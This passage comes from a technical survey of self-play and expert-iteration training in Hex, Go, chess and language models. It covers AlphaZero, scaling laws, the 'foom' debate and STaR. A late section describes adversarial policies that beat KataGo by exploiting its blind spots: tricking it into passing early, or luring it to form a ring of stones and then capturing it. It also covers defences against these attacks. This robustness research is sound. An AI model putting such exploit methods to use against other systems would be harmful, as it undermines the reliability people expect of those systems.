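Another experiment comes closer to testing whether a stronger expert trains a stronger apprentice. Anthony and colleagues continued training for equal amounts of time with and without a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. Adding the value network made the expert stronger, and that run also produced the stronger apprentice. However, learning to predict the winner may also have helped the apprentice directly, so the improvement may not be due to the better expert alone.

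*Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) later compared three search methods as experts in 9×9 Hex. Monte Carlo search, the weakest, does not adapt its simulations to earlier results. Policy gradient search adapts them by adjusting a copy of the network during the search, and Monte Carlo tree search adapts them through its tree. The differences between the experts compounded over training, and the networks' strength without search ended up in the same order as that of the searches used to train them.

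The final player trained with policy gradient search beat MoHex 2.0, a strong Hex program, by 375 games to 273. The one trained with Monte Carlo search lost to it by 540 to 108. Each player also used search during these games, so the scores reflect both the trained network and the search. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) recommends switching a search component on and off separately in training and in play, to distinguish a better search from a better network. The comparison of the networks without search is therefore more relevant here.

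### REINFORCE and MoHex

Anthony and colleagues also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a method that makes moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. REINFORCE uses self-play but no search, and the original AlphaGo improved its policy network in essentially this way. Expert iteration learned stronger policies than REINFORCE in less training time.

The blog post suggests two reasons. Imitation is generally easier than reinforcement learning, and the apprentice learns only moves that the search couldn't refute, whereas in ordinary self-play a move only has to beat the current opponent. Both reasons would explain why having a search expert helps. REINFORCE has no expert, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of search from the benefit of updating the expert.

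The final player combined search with the trained policy and value networks, and had learned without human games or any knowledge of Hex beyond the rules. It played against MoHex, whose developers had used human games and mathematical analysis of Hex. MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad tournament in Hex since 2009. The final player won 75.3% of games when both programs used the same number of simulations, and 59.3% and 55.6% under two settings that gave MoHex more time. If these matches also had 162 games, as the percentages suggest, the last result is 90 wins to 72, which is not clearly different from an even match. Training had not yet converged, so these results don't show the most the method can achieve.

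### The missing control

None of these experiments compares the full loop with a fixed-expert run that uses the same amount of computation. Such a run would start from the same apprentice and keep labelling new positions with the original search. Plain search is about twice as fast, so the fixed-expert run could use twice as many simulations or label twice as many positions. The 56% result suggests that extra simulations would not help much, but nobody knows how much the extra positions would have improved the apprentice.

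A reviewer of the draft by Anthony and colleagues asked for a related test comparing the strength of search using the final network with that of search using the network that had only imitated plain search. This would have shown directly how much the later rounds improved the expert. The reviewer also asked for a match between plain and network-guided search with equal time per move.

*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) estimates how well a theorem-proving language model would have done if all the computation used for expert iteration had gone into more proof attempts by the original model. Expert iteration improved results much faster. The estimate is extrapolated from a fitted curve, and the alternative it considers is more search at test time, whereas DAgger would use more imitation. The comparison still addresses the objection that a training loop may look good only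 because it uses more computing power.

### The three questions in Hex

In Hex, a later expert probably teaches better than an earlier one. Adding the first network made the expert far stronger, and in the runs with different experts, the stronger ones produced stronger apprentices. This evidence is indirect. A direct test would train identical beginners on targets from either an early expert or a late one.

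The loop did not change its own procedure. It replaced the network that guides the search, but it did not control the search code, the targets or the training method. Adding the value network partway through training did change the procedure, but the researchers made that decision.

The 2019 paper includes a measurement that bears on the rate question, which the 2017 experiments leave open. With 800 simulations per move, policy gradient search was 466 Elo points stronger than the raw network at epoch 10, 198 points stronger at epoch 230 and 166 points stronger at epoch 450. The last two figures have overlapping margins of error, but the drop from the first is large. So the most an apprentice could gain by copying its expert shrank by more than half at the same search budget. Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues do not report how much of the expert's lead each new apprentice recovered, so the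 actual gain per round could have declined faster or slower. Later scaling studies in Hex measure progress over training more directly.

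## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero applied the kind of loop that Anthony and colleagues used for Hex to full-size Go, where a player may have as many as 362 moves (361 points plus passing). It started from random play in 2017, with only the rules built in. After three days it beat the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, used nearly the same method for chess and shogi as well. DeepMind described both programs in enough detail to separate what improved during training from what the engineers had fixed beforehand.

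### How the search picks a move

AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move, p, and a value, v, which predicts the result for the player to move on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Earlier Go programs judged positions partly by playing fast games to the end. AlphaGo Zero's Monte Carlo tree search relies on the network instead. It builds a tree of positions, and each simulation has three stages:

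1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each step until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. Expansion and evaluation. It runs the network once on the new position. The probabilities become the priors of the moves there, and the value becomes the estimate of the position.
3. Backup. It goes back along the path, adds one to the visit count of each move it followed, and averages the new estimate into that move's value.

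The score in the selection stage comes from a formula called PUCT:

score of a in s = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average value the search has found after move a, or zero if it has not tried the move. P(s, a) is the prior, N(s, a) is the visit count, and the sum is the total number of visits to all moves from s. The constant c sets how much the search explores. In the Hex player, the bonus for a move could only shrink. Here the square root makes it grow while the search visits other moves, so a long enough search tries every move with a positive prior.

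Suppose the network gives three moves, A, B and C, priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose also that every evaluation after A returns 0.1, every evaluation after B returns 0.5, and c is 1. In a real search, the evaluations would shift as the tree grew deeper. All three scores start at zero, so we assume the search tries A first because it has the highest prior.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried |
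|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.100 | A |
| 3 | 0.383 | 0.424 | 0.141 | B |
| 4 | 0.446 | 0.760 | 0.173 | B |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.200 | B |
| 6 | 0.547 | 0.668 | 0.224 | B |
| 7 | 0.590 | 0.647 | 0.245 | B |
| 8 | 0.629 | 0.632 | 0.265 | B |
| 9 | 0.666 | 0.621 | 0.283 | A |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.629 | 0.300 | B |

After ten simulations, A has three visits, B has seven and C has none. The network gave A twice the probability of B, but the search visited B more often because B turned out to have a higher value. The visit shares, 0.3, 0.7 and 0, become the training target for this position. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero picks each move at random, using the visit shares as probabilities, so that the games differ. After that it plays the most visited move.

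The search does not visit C until simulation 33. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training. With that many, B would get about 96% of the visits if C were worth −0.3.

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what this procedure computes. The visit shares approximate the distribution y that maximises

Σₐ Q(a) · y(a) − λ · D(P‖y),

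where D is the measure of mismatch between two distributions used earlier for a model that imitates itself. The first term rewards moves with high values, and the second penalises departures from the network's priors. The weight λ falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of simulations, so a longer search relies more on the values and less on the priors. Both inputs come from the network. Better training can therefore improve the result of the search twice over, through the priors and through the values, while the formula stays the same.

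### The loss function

Each training example holds a position, the visit shares π from the search, and the result z of the game for the player to move, +1 or −1. Silver and colleagues train the network to minimise

loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) · log p(a) + k‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. For a position the network valued at 0.2, the term is 0.64 if the player won and 1.44 if the player lost.

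The second term is the tree-policy loss from Hex, which compares the network's move probabilities with the visit shares. In the example above it is 1.00, and it would fall to 0.61 if the network matched the shares exactly. In the third term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of the network's parameters, and k is 0.0001. This term discourages large parameters, which helps prevent the network from fitting noise in the data.

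The training loss has no term for how well the network will guide the next search or how much a successor network will learn from its games, so any improvement in either is a by-product of better predictions.

### What changes during a run

Training updates only the network's weights, but better weights also improve the search, the opponent and the training data. In the sample games that Silver and colleagues published, the program concentrated on capturing stones after three hours of training, as human beginners do, and was fighting several connected battles across the board after 70 hours.

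The search rule, loss, network architecture, number of simulations and rules of Go stayed the same throughout a run. The optimiser, the method that turns errors into updates, also stayed the same, except that its step size fell from 0.01 to 0.0001 on a schedule the engineers had set in advance.

A fixed rule also determined which network generated the data. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points, and an equally strong network would pass about 2% of the time. The gate was meant to keep the data as good as possible, on the assumption that a stronger player produces better data.

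### The results in Go

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million self-play games, using a network of 20 residual blocks (groups of layers). After 36 hours, the program had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised TPU chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

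For the second run, the team doubled the network to 40 blocks and started again from random play. It lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting player beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but had started from human games, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

| Player, with 5 seconds per move where it searches | Elo rating |
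|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

These victories reflect both the loop and a redesigned network. To isolate the network's effect, Silver and colleagues trained four kinds of network on the same fixed set of self-play games. Switching to residual blocks added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

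The last row of the table shows how much of the final strength depended on search. Without search, the network plays its most probable move and is 2,130 Elo points weaker, which by the Elo formula means it would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. The network's gap to the expert it was trained to imitate was smaller, because that expert searched for only 0.4 seconds per move. Even so, after 29 million games the network had not learned most of what search could add.

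More training can give the network some of the strength that search adds. The network of KataGo, a later open-source program trained in a similar way, is competitive with top professionals without search, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo's training had by then taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor.

### What AlphaZero dropped

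AlphaZero removed several features that suited only Go or turned out to be unnecessary. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the changes.

| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Source of self-play games | Best network so far, chosen by the 55% gate | Latest network, with no gate |
| Result to predict | Win or loss | Expected result, including draws |
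| Symmetry of the board | Rotated and reflected copies, eight per position | Not used |
| Search settings | Tuned for Go | Same for all games, apart from the amount of exploration noise |
| Simulations per move in training | 1,600 | 800 |

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes the final version of AlphaZero. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, with 5,000 TPUs generating the games. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a world-champion program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, another champion program.

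AlphaZero also won 61% of its games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. This shows that the loop can reach this level without a gate to check that each new data generator is stronger than the last. It doesn't show that removing the gate improved training, because several other things changed too, including the batch size, which doubled.

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Only the learning procedure carried over from Go to chess, and DeepMind had made it more general between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero.

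### When search fails to improve the policy

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) shows that AlphaZero can fail to improve its network if the search leaves some moves in the current position untried. Search therefore does not always produce a better policy than the one it started with, although the term "policy improvement operator" suggests that it does.

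In one counterexample, three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Choosing at random with those probabilities is worth 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that tries the two most probable moves finds a value of 0 for both. It then plays one of them, which is worse than not searching.

Without added noise, search with the PUCT formula tries the same two moves, so the visit shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A network that learns these shares perfectly never plays the third move, and its next search returns the same shares. More rounds therefore leave the loop at a policy worth 0, although a policy worth 1 was available.

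The loss doesn't reveal the problem, because the network matches its target as well as it can. A gate would prevent a network that plays no better from being promoted, but it can't fix the search.

AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the current position so that the search may try moves it would otherwise neglect. Danihelka and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee improvement either, because noise can make an already optimal policy worse. In practice, the problem arises when there are few simulations relative to the number of moves, and AlphaZero works well when there are many.

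Their repair draws a random number g(a) for each move from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the move's probability. The move with the highest sum is then an ordinary random draw from the policy. Instead of taking only that move, the method evaluates the n moves with the highest sums and plays the one with the highest

g(a) + log π(a) + σ(q(a)),

where π(a) is the network's probability, q(a) is the value found by the search, and σ is any function that increases with q.

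The proof compares this choice with the one the method would make without σ(q(a)), which is a plain draw from the policy. Both choices use the same random numbers, so adding σ(q(a)) can switch the choice only to a move with a value at least as high. The new choice is therefore no worse for any set of random numbers, and so no worse on average, provided that the search evaluates the moves correctly.

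In the counterexample, the third move is among the top two in about 49% of draws. If σ is steep enough for the value to determine the choice, the expected value rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

Danihelka and colleagues also changed the training target. A target based on visit counts gives zero probability to any move the search did not try. Their target instead assigns such a move the policy's average value, so training does not penalize it just for being untried.

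Gumbel MuZero applies the method to MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. On a 9×9 Go board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. With 400 simulations on the full board, the Gumbel version did at least as well as ordinary MuZero.

Researchers found this fault and redesigned the operator, and they are still working on it. Grill and colleagues proposed replacing the visit shares with the exact distribution those shares approximate, and *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) later gave an efficient way to compute that distribution.

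### The debate over AlphaGo Zero in 2017

AlphaGo Zero revived the argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson about "foom", their word for a very rapid rise in the abilities of one AI system. Yudkowsky responded in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had mostly based his case for foom on self-improvement. But Go programs had gone from no match for professionals to far beyond them in about two years, just because people had improved and simplified the architecture. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement" to get gains that look like foom.

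Yudkowsky also took the result as evidence against Hanson's view that progress depends on accumulated knowledge and on many specialised components from different companies. AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. He granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI.

DeepMind's engineers repeatedly changed the program's design during the two years of progress, but the three-day climb from random play happened under a single design. Only the three-day climb is a gain from the loop, and Yudkowsky did not call either one self-improvement.

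Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the economy. Computer science has long had simple, general tools with superhuman performance at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. In his view, most problems still require complicated combinations of tools, so the success of a simple design at one task is little evidence about general AI.

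AlphaZero's results later that year gave each side some support. The same algorithm worked in three games, so it was more general than a Go program. But all three are two-player games with exact rules and no hidden information, so the results did not answer Hanson's question about the wider economy.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the search as a way to amplify a weak policy by calling it many times. Training then teaches the policy to reach the amplified answer directly, a step now usually called distillation. As the policy improves, so does the amplified version it is trained to match.

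Christiano wanted to find a form of amplification that preserves alignment, meaning that the system's goals remain the ones its developers intend. He thought letting a policy "think longer" might do this, but using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not. A commenter noted that Go has an advantage over such schemes because every simulated game eventually has a winner, which ties the network's estimates to the rules.

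In Christiano's account, the loop converges towards a fixed point of the operator, a policy that amplification no longer changes. How well that policy plays depends on the operator, and repeating a poor form of amplification will not correct its flaws. A good operator might lead to excellent play, but the two-simulation search above has a fixed point at the worst possible policy.

### Teaching, procedure and rate

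A later AlphaGo Zero probably generates better training data than an early one, but DeepMind did not publish a direct test. The closest evidence comes from the original AlphaGo project. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that the progress of successive versions depended on the quality of the self-play data, and that it was crucial to make the fast players that generated the data as strong as possible. Tuning those players added 129 to 300 Elo points in four key versions. The importance of data quality is the developers' judgement, though, and they do not report how much otherwise identical learners gained from the stronger players' data.

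The experiment with four networks had almost the right design for the teaching question, but it trained different learners on the same data. A test of teaching would need to keep the learner fixed and vary the data.

A stronger player does not always produce better training data for the same amount of computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, explains why. Each game gives only one result for learning values, so many games with shallow searches can be more useful than a few with deep searches. But learning which moves to play requires deeper searches. KataGo therefore searched deeply on only a quarter of its turns and trained only on those turns. This mixture beat a variety of fixed search sizes, even though most of the moves in its games came from the shallower, weaker searches.

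The training loop did not change its own procedure, except for one number in its rules for collecting data. To save time, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that looked lost, and it adjusted the threshold for resigning automatically by a method the engineers had fixed. It played 10% of games to the end regardless and used them to keep the share of mistaken resignations below 5%.

Silver and colleagues changed the search constants between runs. They tuned the search for the 40-day run with the network from the three-day run, using Bayesian optimisation, in which a program proposes settings, tests them and uses a statistical model of the results to choose the next ones. The first run therefore helped to improve the second run's procedure, but only because engineers set up the tuning, and the tuning program itself did not improve.

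In *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training*, Wu, Wei and Wu (2020) tuned hyperparameters during training. They trained 16 agents together, each with its own learning rate (the size of its updates) and weight on the value term of the loss. After each round of games, the three weakest agents copied the networks and hyperparameters of the three strongest, and the program multiplied the copied hyperparameters by 0.8 or 1.2.

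On the 9×9 board, the average learning rate rose at first and then fell to about a tenth of its starting value, much like the schedules people choose by hand. On the full board, the best agent won up to 74% of games against the program ELF OpenGo, compared with 47% for an agent trained without this tuning that had stopped improving. Here the loop does revise part of its learning procedure, but the rule that makes the revisions stays fixed, so the improver in the narrow sense does not improve.

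Human revisions have had much larger effects. Wu's changes to the search, the training targets and the network let KataGo overtake ELF OpenGo with about one-fiftieth of the computation. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) examines when to stop a search, where to start games and which stored positions to reuse. In an August notice (KataGo, 2026), KataGo's developers said they were switching the self-play run to transformers, a different kind of network that they had found stronger and more efficient.

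The two runs of AlphaGo Zero suggest that its rate of improvement fell with more training. The first run passed 4,000 Elo points after three days, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017). The second used six times as many games and a network twice as deep, but finished less than 1,200 points higher. The comparison is rough because the runs were separate, though the larger network should have given the second run an advantage.

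The slowdown may have a different cause from the one in Hex, where search's lead over the network shrank. In Go, search still added a great deal at the end of training. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a study of Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, found that doubling the search made even the final model about 200 points stronger, and attributed the limit to the network's capacity. If so, the expert was still well ahead, but the apprentice had become too small to learn the stronger play that search produced. A larger network might have restored the pace of improvement, but AlphaGo Zero's training loop had no way to enlarge the network.

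## How self-play gains change as training grows

The two runs of AlphaGo Zero suggest that gains from self-play slow down, but two runs are too few to tell how much of the slowdown came from the size of the network. Later researchers used the same method to train hundreds of smaller agents, varying the network and the length of training, and measured how playing strength depends on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used. Researchers call such a relationship a scaling law.

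### Hex from random to perfect play

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero agents on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Their networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing 1,024 games between each pair. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones set its Elo rating to zero, and an agent's rating shows how far it is from perfect play.

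For each amount of training compute, Jones took the best agent of any size. The curve of these agents' ratings has the same shape on every board. With very little compute, agents play no better than random. Their ratings then rise by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute and level off at a rating of zero, where the best agents are roughly even with MoHex. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven and widens the gap between random and perfect play by about 500 points.

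A single training run improves and then plateaus. The overall curve keeps rising because larger networks, whose sizes Jones chose, overtake smaller ones. A designer can therefore get the steady 500-point gain by moving to larger networks, but a loop with one fixed network slows down sooner.

Jones also measured how far training can replace search. The agents searched 64 positions per move in training, but they can search more or fewer when they play. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much playing compute at the same strength. At this rate, an agent that searches 60 positions per move could play as well with four after ten times the training, if its network stayed the same size. Jones had expected play to need much less compute than training. Jones's explanation is that a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to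 improve play in every possible position. However, training is done only once, while the agent has to search at every move.

In the chess experiments in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, a small network reached 1,658 Elo without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. It gained an average of about 320 points for each tenfold increase in search.

### Connect Four and Pentago

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) studied AlphaZero agents in Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. In both games, the best agents gained about 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, less than half the rate Jones found in Hex. In Connect Four, the ratings levelled off within 10 points of a solver, a program that plays perfectly. Neumann and Gros do not know why the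 rate was higher in Hex, though the games differ and Jones varied the depth of the networks as well as their width.

They also show what a straight line in Elo means for the odds of winning. The Elo system assigns each player a strength γ, and player i's expected score against player j is γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). The rating is the logarithm of this strength:

Elo = 400 · log₁₀ γ.

If the rating rises by c points for each tenfold increase in compute C, then playing strength γ follows a power law, proportional to C^(c/400). The exponent is 0.55 for Connect Four and Pentago, and about 1.25 for Hex, using Jones's rounded slope.

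Neumann and Gros found that the best network size grows roughly as compute to the power 0.6, so a developer with ten times the compute should use a network about four times as large. Training should also stop long before the network stops improving, because a larger network would make better use of the remaining compute. If the same rule holds for Go, AlphaGo Zero's network could have been up to 100 times larger for the compute it used. The long, nearly flat end of its training curve fits this estimate. But the rule comes from simpler networks and much smaller games, and smaller networks also choose moves faster.

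### The cost of equal gains

Suppose every round of training uses one unit of compute and a designer always uses the best network size. If the rating rises by c points per tenfold increase in total compute, round k adds c · log₁₀(k / (k − 1)) points.

| Round | Gain at the Hex slope of 500 | Gain at the Connect Four slope of 220 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 151 | 66 |
| 3 | 88 | 39 |
| 10 | 23 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 |

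To gain another 200 points, a developer needs 2.5 times as much compute in Hex and about 8 times as much in Connect Four. Five such gains would take 100 times the original compute in Hex and about 35,000 times in Connect Four, if playing strength had no upper limit in either game.

In Hex, doubling the compute multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 2.4, so each extra unit of compute improves the odds more than the last. In Connect Four, doubling the compute multiplies the odds by only about 1.5, so the gains shrink on this scale too.

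In both games, the gains eventually shrink on any scale with an upper limit, such as the percentage of games won. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of chess programs. They may keep getting stronger for a long time, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from further progress.

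These slopes can be compared with that of a simple guessing game, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. A player with ten draws beats a player with one in 10 games out of 11, a lead of 400 Elo points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this slope as a reference for agents built on language models, where a steeper curve means the agent uses compute more efficiently than independent attempts would. The slope for Hex is somewhat above the reference, and the slope for Connect Four is well below it. The comparison is loose for self-play because training is not a series of independent guesses.

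### Why the power laws appear and when they fail

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trace the power laws to how often each position occurs in the training games. Every game starts from the same position and then branches, so a few early positions are very common and most later ones are rare. In Connect Four and Pentago, a position's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, as with words in a language, so the hundredth most common position appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one.

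A theory developed for language models assumes that networks learn the most frequent things first, and that larger networks learn more of them. Each additional thing learned is rarer and so improves average performance less, which produces a power law. AlphaZero partly fits this theory. Its predictions of the winner are most accurate in common positions, even though these come early in the game and are the hardest for a solver. But Neumann and Gros don't fully explain how errors in individual positions determine an Elo rating.

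The pattern does not hold in checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds, where larger networks played worse beyond a certain size. Players remove pieces from the board in both games, so different games often end in the same few positions, which become unusually common in the training data. The largest Oware networks learned these endings better than smaller networks did, but their performance on openings first improved and then declined.

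Neumann and Gros suggest that this happens because the values of endings are almost fixed, while the values of opening positions keep changing as the policy improves. If they are right, improving the policy made part of its training data harder to learn from. Their explanation is still a hypothesis, and different training settings produced stronger Oware agents.

More recently, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) extended the scaling laws to reinforcement learning without an opponent or search. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, they trained agents on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They treated each test level as a match, won by the agent with the higher score, and calculated Elo ratings from the results. The fitted gains were 241 and 224 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, close to those in Connect Four.

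Their two largest runs used 100 times as much compute as the runs used for the fit, and both finished about 80 points below the prediction. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase added only about 120 points to agents with the recommended network size. The slope may therefore fall as training grows, even when play is still far from perfect. A smaller Craftax network also outperformed a larger one for part of the training range, while the agents were switching from fighting enemies to learning how to enter a dungeon. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law holds for every environment.

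### Strong play and perfect play

Self-play in Hex plateaus at zero Elo because the agent then plays perfectly and can't improve further. Most tasks have no known perfect solution, so this plateau doesn't predict where a system that writes software or does research would stop improving. The steady improvement before the plateau may not carry over to other tasks either. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) contrasts board games with self-play in which one model sets problems for another, where a clever enough problem-setter can leave the solver with nothing useful to learn.

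Even in a solved game, a strong agent may be far from perfect. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) compared the moves of AlphaZero agents in Connect Four with a solver's. The agents agreed with the solver on 78.5% of moves, and all 60 games contained errors. In positions reached by random moves, agreement fell to 59%. Some of these errors may be harmless, since the solver favours the fastest win and a slower winning move can count as an error, but the agents also turned winning positions into draws or losses. The errors are not inevitable, since Neumann and Gros trained agents that played almost as well as a solver.

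Kong and colleagues then added the solver's moves as an extra training target. Agreement in Connect Four rose to 85%. On one board in Chomp, a game of taking bites from a grid, it rose from 47% to 100%. The self-play games had not provided this information, at least within the training budget.

### How adversaries beat superhuman Go programs

Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports a large exception. Its adversaries trained with an AlphaZero-style method, but they played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of themselves. During search, they used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

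The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. The team blocked this trick with a handwritten rule and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The second adversary won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

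Amateurs can easily beat the second adversary, even though training it took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. An expert Go player on the team learned the ring attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. In self-play, both sides use this network. If it overrates the safety of a ring, neither side is likely to attack one, so the game results don't reveal the mistake. Search can make the same mistake because it uses the same network to evaluate positions. A deeper search may find the capture, which probably explains why the adversary won less often when KataGo searched more.

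KataGo's very long self-play training did not expose the weakness. The adversary found it by learning in much the same way, but from games against KataGo rather than against itself.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. A later network beat the original adversary in all 50 test games while searching only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against that network when the network searched 4,096 positions per move.

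Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of the kind of network KataGo uses.

| Defence | Adversary | Positions searched per move by the defender | Adversary's win rate |
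|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play from attack positions, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Self-play from attack positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

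The defences did help. The separately trained adversary in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions. KataGo also learned to resist any particular attack with little compute, but this protected it poorly against new versions of the attack that a person could answer just as easily. Because the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. Playing an opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way does little to make a program explore unfamiliar ones.

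### The rate question in games

The same amount of compute adds fewer Elo points later in training than earlier. In Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, each equal gain in Elo requires multiplying compute by the same factor, until the agents approach perfect play. Gains slow sooner in a loop that keeps one network, and in Oware and checkers a larger network can make the results worse.

Later policies could produce smaller gains even if they are better teachers, because the remaining mistakes may be rarer or harder to correct. The scaling studies cannot separate this effect from a change in teaching quality, because they change the network, the amount of data and the policy that generates the data together. They do show that, in these games, any improvement in teaching was too small to keep the Elo gain per unit of compute from falling.

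## Language models trained on their own verified answers

A language model can run a loop like AlphaGo Zero's by generating solutions and training on the ones a checker accepts. The checker may compare a mathematical answer with an answer key or run a program against tests. In most of the work below, people supply both the problems and the checker, though in other systems a model judges solutions or invents problems.

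Two of the best-known methods retrain the same starting model in every round, so they come close to testing the teaching question directly, which the Go experiments did not do.

### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and a prompt containing a few worked examples. STaR stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. Each round has four steps:

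1. The model writes a rationale, meaning step-by-step reasoning, and an answer for each problem.
2. The program keeps the rationales that lead to the right answer.
3. The original GPT-J trains on these rationales.
4. The newly trained model writes the rationales for the next round.

A problem that the model gets wrong adds nothing to the training data, so the model stops improving when it stops solving new problems. To avoid this, Zelikman and colleagues show the model the right answer to a problem it has failed and ask it for a rationale that leads to that answer. They remove the hint before training on the rationale, as if the model had found it unaided.

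| Test | GPT-J with worked examples | GPT-J trained on answers alone | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, everyday questions with five choices | 36.6% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics in words | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and trained directly on the answers. By the end, STaR with hints had usable rationales for 86.7% of the training questions. On GSM8K, it had them for only 28.7% after more than 36 rounds, and hints accounted for just 0.5% of the problems.

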